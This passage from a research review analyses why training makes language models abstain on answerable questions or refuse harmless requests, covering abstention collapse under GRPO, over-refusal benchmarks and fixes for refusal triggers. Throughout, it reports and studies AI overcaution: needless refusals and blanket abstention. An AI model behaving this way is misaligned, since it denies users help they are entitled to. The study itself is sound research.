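In theory, the collapse isn't permanent. As c slowly changes, a growing share of the few remaining answers are to questions worth answering, and eventually their average score turns positive and pushes b back up. This can take a very long time. Che and colleagues simulated a mixture in which half the questions had a 90% chance of a right answer and half had a 20% chance. With λ = 4.5 and a strong confidence signal, the best policy answered 47% of questions, but the trained policy, taking whichever option was more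 likely, answered none after 10,000 units of training time. With λ = 1, the average accuracy of 55% was above the 50% threshold, and the policy didn't collapse.

### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on short questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They restricted the first token of each response to two options, one that began an answer and one that refused and ended the response, so they could directly read the model's probability of answering. Before training, the model was right between 15% and 35% of the time on 80% of the training questions, and at least 90% of the time on the rest. The threshold was again 82%.

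In all three runs, the median probability of answering on 500 held-out questions of the easier kind fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When forced to answer these questions, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept their KL anchor and the same random draws. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three repetitions, which is good evidence that penalties on the hard questions closed the gate on the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was zero and the anchor gradient was below 0.000000001. In the control, the reward gradient was 108 in size at the same step.

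A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version partly recovered from its collapse. When it had the option to abstain, this model started out answering only about half of the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943 the median recovered to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model probably still abstained on about a third of these questions. The control run climbed to 93% within ten steps and never dipped.

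These experiments show that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does. Both models belong to one family, and the researchers built the training mixture to meet the first condition by a wide margin. After people rechecked 3,600 answers to correct for right answers the automatic grader had missed, average accuracy on the mixture was about 46%, far below the 82% needed. The special first token also made abstaining a cleaner choice than it is for a model that refuses in its own words. The proof for whole responses assumes that answers and refusals depend on separate parameters, which is not true of an ordinary language model, so the experiments test a case the proof does not cover.

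But the first condition may be easy to meet on difficult questions. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 leaderboard that gave more than 36 leading models +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Only three scored above zero, so the others gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

### How normalisation erases the size of the penalty

The full-model runs subtracted an average from each score but did not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO normally does both, and the division creates a second gap between the stated penalty and the learned threshold.

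Suppose a group contains only two different rewards, a and b, with a the higher, and a share f of the responses earned a. The standard deviation is (a − b)√(f(1 − f)), and a response that earned a is (1 − f)(a − b) above the average. Dividing one by the other gives these advantages:

- √((1 − f)/f) for each response that earned a,
- −√(f/(1 − f)) for each response that earned b.

The difference a − b cancels, so in a group of eight with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets −2.65 and each abstention gets +0.38, whether λ is 1 or 100. If the one answer is right, it gets +2.65.

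When a model rarely answers, nearly every group that contains an answer contains only one. The push towards answering is then proportional to 2q − 1, where q is the model's success rate on the question. This changes sign at q = 50%, so GRPO in effect trains with λ = 1. If the designer chose λ = 4.5, the model should abstain on questions with a success rate below 82%, but it learns to answer those between 50% and 82%.

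When the model answers often, groups mix right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and the size of λ still matters. Training can therefore push the model in one direction when it answers often and in the other when it seldom answers. For example, with λ = 4.5, groups of eight and a question that the model gets right 70% of the time when it answers, the average push over all possible groups is towards abstaining if the model nearly always answers and towards answering if it seldom does. The two balance at an answer rate of about 70%, whereas under Chow's rule the model would never answer this question. Larger groups lower the balance point.

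Che and colleagues checked this by training only a four-parameter gate on top of a frozen model, with λ set to 1, 4 and 9. When answers were rare, the push didn't depend on λ. The regimes should change at an answer rate of about 1/G, where G is the group size. Quadrupling G from 64 to 256 moved this point by a factor of 3.79.

Even with normalisation, hard questions can make the model abstain on easy ones, because questions below 50% accuracy still push the shared bias down. Normalisation also can't restart learning once the model has almost stopped answering. If the model answers 0.1% of the time, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions, and every advantage in them is zero. Some training methods discard such groups and sample replacements. Che and colleagues prove that the collapse then takes fewer updates but the same number of sampled responses.

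### What happens when the reward for abstaining varies

With rewards of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for abstaining, Chow's rule puts the confidence threshold for answering at (1 + r)/2. The sweep of r in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* departed from this rule, as coverage dropped abruptly between r = −1 and r = −0.9 and changed little afterwards.

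Normalisation offers one explanation. The experiments sampled five responses per question. Early in training abstentions are rare, so a typical group with an abstention has one abstention and four attempts. If all four attempts are wrong, the abstention is better by 0.1 at r = −0.9 and by 1 at r = 0, but normalisation turns both differences into an advantage of +2. At r = −1 all five rewards are equal and the advantage is zero. If one attempt is right, the abstention gets about −0.4 at r = −0.9. Averaging over the possible numbers of right answers gives the success rate at which the push towards abstaining changes sign:

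| Reward for abstaining | Threshold under Chow's rule | Break-even with normalised groups |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.9 | 5% | 30% |
| −0.75 | 12.5% | 33% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 62.5% |

The last column jumps exactly where coverage dropped, then rises slowly. As abstentions become more common, groups with a single answer come to dominate, and the break-even moves towards 50% for every r between −1 and 1.

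Later runs in the same work are consistent with this. Retraining three models with the reward for abstaining, r, set to −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should have moved the threshold from 25% to 75%, but coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and data set. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, it was 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7%. In the ninth combination, Llama on PopQA, the model answered more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher.

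The shared-bias mechanism is a less likely cause of the drop at r = −0.9. At that reward, answering everything beats abstaining on everything if average accuracy exceeds 5%, and even the policy trained at r = 0 answered at least 14% of all questions correctly. A simpler possible explanation is that the model gets many questions wrong every time and should therefore skip them at any threshold above zero. If few questions have intermediate success rates, moving the threshold further should change little. Comparing coverage with the distribution of per-question success rates would help distinguish these explanations.

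The medical exam results from Jha and colleagues fit the first condition for collapse better. Granite's abstention rate jumped when the threshold passed the model's average accuracy. Above that point, answering every question scores worse than abstaining on every question. Qwen's threshold stayed below its average accuracy in every run, and its abstention rate rose gradually.

Jha and colleagues also trained Granite on competition mathematics. They first fine-tuned it to say "I don't know" where it had been wrong, then varied r in separate reinforcement-learning runs:

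| Reward for abstaining | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | 5.4% | 25.2% | 69.4% |
| −0.9 | 6.6% | 24.6% | 68.8% |
| −0.75 | 12.4% | 29.0% | 58.6% |
| −0.5 | 44.4% | 21.3% | 33.7% |
| −0.25 | 81.2% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| 0 | 96.1% | 1.9% | 2.0% |

At r = 0 the model answered almost nothing, although the original Granite got about half of these problems right. Much of the problem was that fine-tuning had lowered the model's accuracy. At r = −0.95 it attempted nearly everything and got only 27% of its attempts right. At that accuracy, abstaining earns more expected reward than answering once r rises above −0.47, which is close to where abstentions began to replace answers.

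These runs show no jump at r = −0.9. With eight responses sampled per question, the normalised break-even at that reward is about 24%, just below the model's accuracy on its attempts. The results are therefore compatible with the calculation but don't test it closely.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model never to abstain, because it can reinforce abstentions only if the model samples some. Without the fine-tuning stage, Granite said "I don't know" to 0.03% of the mathematics problems, and training at r = −0.25 reduced this to zero.

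### The same reward with and without collapse

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collapse into abstaining that begins within the groups of responses that GRPO samples for each question. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were trained with GRPO on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, the most common groups that affect abstaining were those with only wrong answers and abstentions. In such groups, abstentions get a positive advantage whenever they earn more reward than wrong answers. This can push the model towards abstaining before it has learned to produce more right answers. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. With larger batches, it lost accuracy early but kept answering some questions.

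Gao and colleagues change the reward according to the group. If any response is right, abstaining earns −1, and if none is right, it earns +1. During the first stage of training, half of the questions instead give +1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups without a right answer produce no push. These are the final results on Natural Questions, in percent:

| Model and training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
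|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Llama, +1/0/−1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen, untrained | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen, +1/0/−1 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

KARL preserved more right answers, but it also set a lower threshold for answering. In a group of eight responses with one abstention, the other seven are all wrong with probability (1 − q)^7, where q is the probability that an answer is right. Before normalisation, answering and abstaining then have the same expected reward when q is about 20%, compared with 50% under the fixed reward. Some of KARL's extra answers, right and wrong, therefore come from the lower threshold. Under the original +1/0/−1 scoring, KARL gains 26.0 points per hundred questions for Llama against 23.4 for the fixed reward, but only 2.1 for Qwen against 6.8. The fixed-reward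 Qwen model, which looks too cautious because it abstained on 83% of questions, is therefore the better of the two trained Qwen models under the scoring rule used to train it.

Starting with the simple reward on all questions was worse. The model stopped abstaining in the first stage and never resumed, because it no longer sampled any abstentions for the second stage to reward.

The clearest case of this reward working is *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions. With retrieved documents in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers on CRAG fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and it abstained on the remaining 24.0%. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time. During training, abstentions became more common in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions,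 and less common in groups that also had a right answer.

As expected, the model also abstained more often as r increased, on 15.4% of questions at r = −0.5, 24.0% at r = 0 and 33.7% at r = 0.5. This range is wider than the later replications found, but still modest given that the threshold should have moved from 25% to 75%.

Che and colleagues see no contradiction with their theory, because *TruthRL* uses λ = 1 and the effective penalty of 1 under normalisation is therefore the intended one. They also suggest that retrieved documents make answering everything score better than abstaining, so the first condition doesn't hold. The results support this for the runs with documents, where a version that Wei and colleagues trained with a simple right-or-wrong reward hardly ever abstained and got 60.3% right, well above the 50% threshold.

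The results without documents fit this explanation less well. The version that always answered got only 42.8% of questions right, so answering everything lost points. The model trained with the three-way reward still got 38.7% right and abstained on 45%. If it was also trained without documents, the first condition held and the model did not collapse. A full-sized model may have so many ways to tell questions apart that the bounded readout describes it poorly, or the loss from answering everything may have been too small to make the model abstain on everything before it learned to tell questions apart.

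*TIAR* also kept λ at 1 and avoided collapse on the CRAG questions. It adds its correction for abstentions after normalisation, because including it in the reward would change the group's average and spread, weakening the signal for rare right answers. Putting the correction in the reward lowered accuracy by 0.76 points relative to the fixed reward. Adding it after normalisation left accuracy almost unchanged and improved a combined measure of how accurately and completely the model abstained on 17 of 31 test sets. These were single runs of 20 steps on 656 questions, so small differences mean little. The short training doesn't by itself explain why the model didn't collapse, since Che and colleagues' model collapsed within ten steps.

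### One decision per response and one bias for all questions

Collapse depends mostly on how penalties spread between questions, rather than on the size of the unit that the grader penalises. Penalties on hard questions moved a bias that also governed easy ones, and narrowing the penalty to part of each response would leave that bias in place. The answers in these experiments were also short, so penalising the whole response amounted to penalising its single claim. In Che and colleagues' runs, whole-response credit did penalise the token responsible for the lost points, which was the one that committed the model to answering.

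If a model could abstain on individual claims, it would decide whether to abstain many times per response instead of once. The same mechanism could still teach it to leave out nearly everything if those decisions shared a bias and most claims had a lower expected reward than abstaining. But the model would have more chances to learn which claims are worth including, since a biography that leaves out eight claims and keeps two still provides feedback on those two.

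The unit of scoring matters more through the first condition. With λ = 1, a model that is 90% sure of each of ten independent claims gains points on average by answering under per-claim scoring but loses them under all-or-nothing scoring, so only all-or-nothing scoring meets the condition. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore expose a model to collapse on questions where per-claim scoring would not. A flat penalty that still gives credit for correct claims has the opposite effect, because it lets long answers gain points at lower accuracy.

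## How much over-refusal does safety training cause, and why does it spread to harmless requests?

A model that learns to refuse dangerous requests often also refuses harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about killing weeds. Developers encountered this problem as soon as they began training chatbots on human preferences.

### From evasive answers to tests of over-refusal

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant on people's choices between pairs of responses. In some conversations people asked for help, and in others they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of two responses. A bare "I can't answer that" was rarely the more harmful one, so it scored well, and needless refusals on these prompts drew almost no penalty. The assistant learned to refuse many controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive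 for the rest of the conversation.

Anthropic addressed evasiveness later that year in *Constitutional AI*. A model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers according to written principles, and a model then chose the better of two responses. The researchers wanted the assistant to explain its objections instead of dodging the question, and they found that the trained assistant was almost never evasive, though models trained for too long tended to add stock reassurances. Evasiveness fell even though the feedback still applied to whole responses rather than smaller parts of them.

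In 2023, Touvron and colleagues at Meta measured how the amount of safety data affected Llama 2. They trained six versions on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding a different share of about 100,000 safety examples to each. False refusals became more common as the amount of safety data increased. They stayed rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more frequent on 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas crack".

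Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran a smaller experiment of this kind in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They used GPT-3.5 to turn 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers into instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house". GPT-3.5 also wrote safe responses, mostly refusals. The researchers then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 20,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca data set, plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples.

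Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, or 2.4% to 4.8% of the training data, made it much less harmful. With 2,000 examples, or 9%, it refused more than half of 50 harmless test prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

Standard tests did not detect this change, so a developer who relied only on them would have seen no reason to stop adding refusals. A judge preferred the model's responses to those of a reference model 30% of the time without safety examples and 33% of the time with 2,000. Accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test, stayed at 77%.

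Bianchi and colleagues also found that refusals can spread too little. Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse harmful instructions. Refusals could therefore spread to a harmless prompt with similar words but not to a harmful one with a different grammatical form.

This experiment used supervised fine-tuning, which involves no negative scores. Over-refusal on this scale therefore doesn't require a whole-response penalty.

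The 50 harmless prompts came from an early version of XSTest, a test by Röttger and colleagues that now has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful counterparts. Some of the harmless prompts use dangerous words in another sense ("kill time") or with a harmless target ("kill weeds in my garden"). Others ask about discrimination against nonsensical groups, such as why black olives are weaker than men. In the original evaluation, the largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts with its default system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 14% without it. Removing the system prompt therefore eliminated much of the over-refusal without retraining.

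Cui and colleagues built a much larger test, OR-Bench, in 2024. Language models wrote harmful prompts, rewrote them as harmless ones that still looked risky, and checked the results. This produced about 80,000 prompts, including roughly 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused. The test also includes 600 harmful prompts. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9.

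Refusal rates on the hard set don't measure how often a model refuses in ordinary use, because the set consists of prompts that models had already refused. The rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page, which covers 26 models, identifies refusals by their stock phrases, so it can miss a response that avoids the question without using one.

### How often current models refuse harmless requests

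Many models now do too well on the older tests for the scores to tell them apart. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated.

Anthropic also reports that its newest models themselves rarely over-refuse. It found "very low rates of over-refusal" in Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on prompts concerning its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias. It reports that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model while still responding safely to most harmful requests. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and low rates on these topics don't rule out higher rates on others.

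Filters outside the model are now an important source of blocked requests. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that send some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified interventions, so the share of sessions with false alarms must be lower.

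Refusal rates vary widely by topic, which the average doesn't show. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 fell back to the older model on about 8% of tasks in a general test of economically useful work, mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another company that tests models, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions.

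Comparing Fable with Mythos helps separate the effects of filters from those of training. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. If Fable blocks a harmless request that Mythos answers under the same conditions, the difference comes from the safeguards and is not evidence about the penalties used to train the model.

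A filter also has a threshold for blocking, which its developer may deliberately set low. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* links the strict limits on Fable 5 to its hacking abilities, which, without safeguards, would match those of Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 likewise attributes the choice of a wider safety margin to the model's increased cyber capabilities. The company expected its classifiers to keep blocking some benign or borderline uses, but with fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

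Weighing harmful answers against needless refusals favours this kind of caution. If greater capability makes a harmful answer as bad as 40 needless refusals instead of 20, the estimated risk of harm at which the filter refuses falls from 4.8% to 2.4%. The filter then blocks more harmless requests, even if it estimates risk just as accurately as before.

On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index that covers both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. It uses harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index combines four public evaluations, including a version of OR-Bench, with a new test of whether refusals withstand common adversarial techniques. Its topics include offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical and nuclear weapons.

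The score is an average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. A model can't earn the top score by refusing everything, but the score can still hide over-refusal. Suppose refusals had twice the weight of compliance in an ordinary weighted average. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 96. A model that got 96% of each kind right would also score 96, but it would refuse 4% of harmless requests instead of 10%. Measuring over-refusal therefore requires the two rates separately.

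Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally without safety classifiers, so filters can affect only the proprietary models' scores. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a motivated attacker could obtain, but comparing the two groups' scores doesn't isolate the effect of training.

The index also starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and it leaves out areas where the right response depends heavily on judgment or context. Its results therefore mainly show whether models can distinguish clear cases, and are less useful for predicting how a model would handle the question about poisonous gas from cleaning products.

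### More refusals in the training data

The simplest explanation for over-refusal is that the training data contain too many refusals compared with answers to similar-looking harmless prompts. Suppose the ordinary data include 30 harmless prompts with the word "kill", and every 500 safety examples include 15 harmful prompts with the same word. If the developer adds 500 safety examples, 15 of the 45 "kill" prompts are paired with refusals, or a third. With 2,000 safety examples, it is 60 of 90, or two thirds. A model that could recognise only this word and always gave the more likely response would answer every "kill" prompt in the first case and refuse every one in the second.

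By Elkan's theorem, quadrupling the refusals in this way lowers a refusal threshold of 50% to 20%. Bianchi and colleagues found that exaggerated refusals became more common as they added safety examples, which is the direction the theorem predicts. The form of the labels didn't change, so granularity can't explain the increase.

Over-refusal depends on both the number of refusals in the training data and the number of examples of harmless prompts that sound alarming, which counteract the refusals. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their training data contained too few prompts like those in XSTest, in which case training would have barely penalized needless refusals of such prompts.

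### Harmless cues learned with harmful ones

A harmful request usually has harmless parts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as customers. "Can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless, but a model that learns to refuse the whole request may also associate these phrases with refusal. The researchers call such cues refusal triggers.

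To test this idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each harmful training prompt while keeping as much of the rest as possible. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet "legally and securely". If GPT-4o would not answer a cleaned-up prompt, they repeated the process. GPT-4o then reworded the prompts at three levels, each further from the original. At the third level, the filing-cabinet request asked only how to obtain documents safely in an office.

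Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 modified to refuse less. They varied the weight of the refusal examples relative to answers to harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts the model refused.

| Harmless prompts | Before safety training | Refusal examples only | 20% weight on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal triggers | 3.6 | 100 | 71.4 |
| Reworded, level 1 | 3.2 | 100 | 70.6 |
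| Reworded, level 2 | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Reworded, level 3 | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The middle column is close to the case in which refusing carries no penalty. The model refuses nearly everything there, so the column provides little evidence about particular cues. In the more informative last column, refusals fell by 26 percentage points as the wording moved away from the training prompts, which is what the trigger explanation predicts. But the model still refused 45% of the most distant versions, compared with 2% before safety training. Much of the increase was therefore not specific to the closest wording.

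A second experiment trained Llama 2 with a method that places a short compliant opening before each refusal. With the same 20% weight on refusals, the refusal rate fell from 67% for the triggers to 32% at level 3. Before this training, the rates were already 22% and 3%, so some of the decline probably occurred because rewording made the prompts milder.

The researchers also compared the model's internal activations for harmless user questions with those for the refusal triggers. The questions the model refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. This correlation supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a risky-sounding question could resemble the triggers and be refused for other reasons.

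In the most useful test, Xue and colleagues varied the harmless examples used to train Llama 3. One version trained on about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, and the other on 248 harmless examples based on the refusal triggers. Both versions also trained on harmful prompts paired with refusals. The researchers used stock phrases to identify refusals, and the results below are percentages.

| Result | Before safety training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
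|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmless prompts from JailbreakBench | 10 | 96 | 56 |
| Refused hard prompts from OR-Bench | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Refused general user questions | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Refused school mathematics problems | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Did not refuse harmful prompts, average of three tests | 83.4 | 0.5 | 4.4 |

Replacing the large ordinary set, Alpaca, with the small matched set cut average refusals across all five tests of harmless prompts from 90% to 29%. The share of harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse rose by about four percentage points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a less cautious threshold, but the much larger drop in refusals of harmless prompts suggests that the model also became better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. With Qwen2.5, average refusals of harmless prompts similarly fell from 67% to 28%.

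Xue and colleagues write that their method reduced refusals of harmless prompts below the starting level, but in their figures for Llama 3, the refusal rates are higher than before safety training on all five tests. Matching the harmless examples to the harmful ones reduced over-refusal without eliminating it.

The model's refusal of school mathematics problems suggests that overlap with harmful topics wasn't the only cause. The model may have learned to refuse prompts that didn't look like Alpaca examples, since style alone could separate most harmless training prompts from the harmful ones. The matched examples would remove this shortcut because they share the style and much of the content of the harmful prompts. That would also explain why the matched examples restored answers to mathematics problems without needing to contain mathematics. Bianchi and colleagues used similar ordinary data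 and didn't see widespread refusal of general instructions, so the result probably depends on how the training weighted or presented the two kinds of example.

### What a refusal label leaves out

A single refusal label for a whole prompt doesn't mark which part of it was harmful. A simple calculation shows how this can cause over-refusal.

Suppose a model's probability of refusing depends on a score that starts at −3, which gives a 5% chance of refusal. Three cues can raise the score: "can you help me", "create a video" and "fake testimonial". For the model to refuse a request containing all three 95% of the time, the score must reach +3, so the cues' weights must add up to 6. If all three weights start at zero, gradient training raises them equally, to 2 each. A harmless request for help creating a video contains the first two cues, so its score is +1 and the model refuses it 73% of the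 time.

Ordinary training examples may include "can you help me" and bring that cue's weight back to zero. If none of them mentions creating a video, that cue and "fake testimonial" each end up with a weight of 3. The harmless request then has a score of 0, and the model refuses it half the time. If we add a matched example, in which someone asks for help creating a video and gets an answer, the whole weight of 6 shifts to "fake testimonial" and the refusal rate for the harmless request returns to 5%.

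The training in this example doesn't identify which words in the user's prompt made refusal appropriate, much as a whole-response penalty doesn't identify which words in a biography the model wrote were false. A finer penalty on the response can identify a dangerous sentence in the model's answer, but not the relevant words in the prompt. It may still help indirectly if it lets the model keep its reward for the harmless parts of an answer.

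The calculation also shows that developers can supply the missing information without marking individual words. They need only a harmful prompt and a harmless prompt that differ in just the relevant words, with a single label for each. In DPO, pairing two nearly identical responses directs credit to a single claim in much the same way.

Ambiguous labels help explain why a model refuses harmless prompts that contain certain words, and the number of refusal examples affects how strong this tendency is. Bianchi and colleagues used the same kind of label for every prompt in their experiments, so their results don't show whether finer labels would have made the model less sensitive to additional safety data.

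### Similarity from before safety training

A model may also confuse two prompts because it represented them similarly before safety training began. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* examines this possibility by repeating the design of Bianchi and colleagues, training three newer models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Two of the models learned to refuse over 90% of harmful prompts, and the third, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refused about 75%. All three also refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts that looked harmful. Both rates rose as training continued.

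The researchers also tracked how likely Qwen2.5-1.5B was to refuse individual prompts during training. Even for "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms", the probability reached about 10% in the early and middle stages. This is only one prompt, but a temporary rise on such an ordinary request would be expected if training first made refusal more likely in general and only later taught the model when to refuse. The shared bias in Che and colleagues' account of collapse could have the same effect.

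Other examples show that the labels can be doubtful. In this comparison, the harmful prompt is "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" The harmless prompt that only seems harmful is about how to eliminate jobs at a company. But the first question could also be about dismissing employees. If such questions are labeled harmful, a model that refuses similar questions about jobs is partly following its training data.

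*Discern Truth from Falsehood* measures how similar two prompts are using K(x′, x), the gradient term from Ren and Sutherland's breakdown of a training step. Here, x is the harmful prompt that the model trains on, and x′ is the harmless prompt that the step may affect.

The researchers tracked the average size of K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that looked harmful and 25 ordinary prompts. Similarity between the first two groups was high from the start and changed little during safety training, which is good evidence that they began close together in the model's representations. The average size of K is less informative about the direction of each effect, because it reduces a large table of positive and negative influences to one positive number.

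The proposed remedy, contrastive refinement, is meant to separate harmless prompts from harmful ones before the model learns to refuse. It uses 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones. At one of the model's intermediate layers, a contrastive loss pulls together the activations of prompts in the same group and pushes apart those of prompts in different groups. The loss acts most strongly on the pairs that are hardest for the model to separate. The later layers stay fixed during this stage, and ordinary safety training follows.

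The theory connects these activations to gradient similarity. If h and h′ are the activations for the two prompts, and the later layers stay fixed, then

‖K(x′, x)‖ ≤ c · h′ᵀQh + Δ.

Here Q is a matrix that weights different directions in the activations, c is a constant and Δ is a small remainder from approximating the model. Moving the activations apart can reduce the upper bound on their gradient similarity, but that alone doesn't prove the similarity has fallen, so the experiments have to show whether the method works.

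In those experiments, contrastive refinement reduced over-refusal across several benchmarks while largely preserving safety and general ability. However, the contrastive stage had already used the 250 harmless prompts from one benchmark, XSTest, so the XSTest results are weak evidence of how well the method handles new prompts. The other benchmarks, such as the 379 seemingly harmful prompts in CoCoNot, are a fairer test.

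Safety training after contrastive refinement still uses whole refusals, so the feedback on responses is no finer than before. The method's success suggests that similarity between prompts contributes to over-refusal and that developers can reduce it with the same coarse labels. The method does use extra information, because someone has to divide the prompts into harmful and harmless groups before the contrastive stage.

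### Stock phrases and reasons for refusing

The response a model learns to imitate may also affect how widely its refusals spread. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides safety responses into a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Training on the rationales alone reduced false refusals and kept safety and resistance to adversarial prompts comparable. The benefit also appeared when the researchers put the examples in the prompt instead of training on them.

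Their explanation is that stock refusals encourage the model to rely on superficial cues, such as the word "shoot". A stock refusal can open the same way for every harmful request, so any feature these requests share can help the model predict that opening. Explaining why it shouldn't help with a burglary takes different words from explaining why it shouldn't help with a poisoning, so the model needs to use more of the request's meaning to predict them.

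This study is more relevant to granularity than the work on triggers or contrastive refinement, because it changes which parts of a response the model learns from. But removing the stock phrases also changes the content of the responses. Without an opening that commits it to refusing, a model might start discussing a risky-sounding request, identify it as harmless and then answer it. The improvement could come from this rather than from more precise credit assignment.

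A grader that counts refusals by searching for "I'm sorry" could miss responses that decline by giving a rationale, and so overstate the benefit of the training method that removed the phrase. A cleaner test would keep the phrase in every training response but exclude its tokens from the loss, then have people judge whether the resulting model answered the harmless requests.

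## Does finer feedback reduce over-refusal in safety training?

Few safety-training experiments change only how finely the feedback divides a response. Methods with finer feedback usually also change what the feedback rewards, which alone can move the refusal threshold. These methods also differ in what they make finer. Some score parts of the output separately, while others grade harm on a longer scale, check more criteria or set a separate penalty for each training example.

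### Separate rewards for reasoning and answer

Kim and Kumar (2026) ran the most direct test in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They think such models over-refuse partly because they avoid thinking through what a suspicious request might mean. On harmful prompts, they therefore separately rewarded reasoning that explored a harmful reading of the request and a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, they rewarded the model for being helpful and not refusing.

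They compared three ways of applying the rewards for harmful prompts, all with GRPO:

- the answer reward alone, applied to every token,
- the sum of the answer and reasoning rewards, applied to every token,
- the reasoning reward applied to the reasoning tokens, and the answer reward to the answer tokens.

The resulting models had combined scores for safety and compliance of 0.892, 0.910 and 0.930. Safety is the share of adversarial harmful requests that a model resisted. Compliance is the share of harmless but alarming-looking requests, from XSTest and two other tests, that it did not refuse.

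The step from 0.892 to 0.910 introduced a new reward, so the gain may come from what the model learned to do in its reasoning. Only the step from 0.910 to 0.930 changes which tokens each reward affects while keeping the rewards and data the same.

Suppose GRPO compares two outputs. The first contains reasoning that explores a harmful reading of the prompt, followed by an unsafe answer. It gets 0.3 for reasoning and 0.2 for the answer. The second has no exploratory reasoning but gives a safe answer, so it gets 0 for reasoning and 1 for the answer. If the rewards are summed, the totals are 0.5 and 1, and training makes every token in the first output less probable, including the exploratory reasoning. Keeping the rewards separate makes that reasoning more probable and only the unsafe answer less probable.

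The training curves show that with summed rewards, the reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and answers to those prompts became less helpful. When Kim and Kumar then skipped updates on outputs whose answers already had the maximum safety reward, the reasoning became less harmful, even though the exploration reward encouraged the opposite. With separate rewards, exploration increased moderately and the answers stayed safe.

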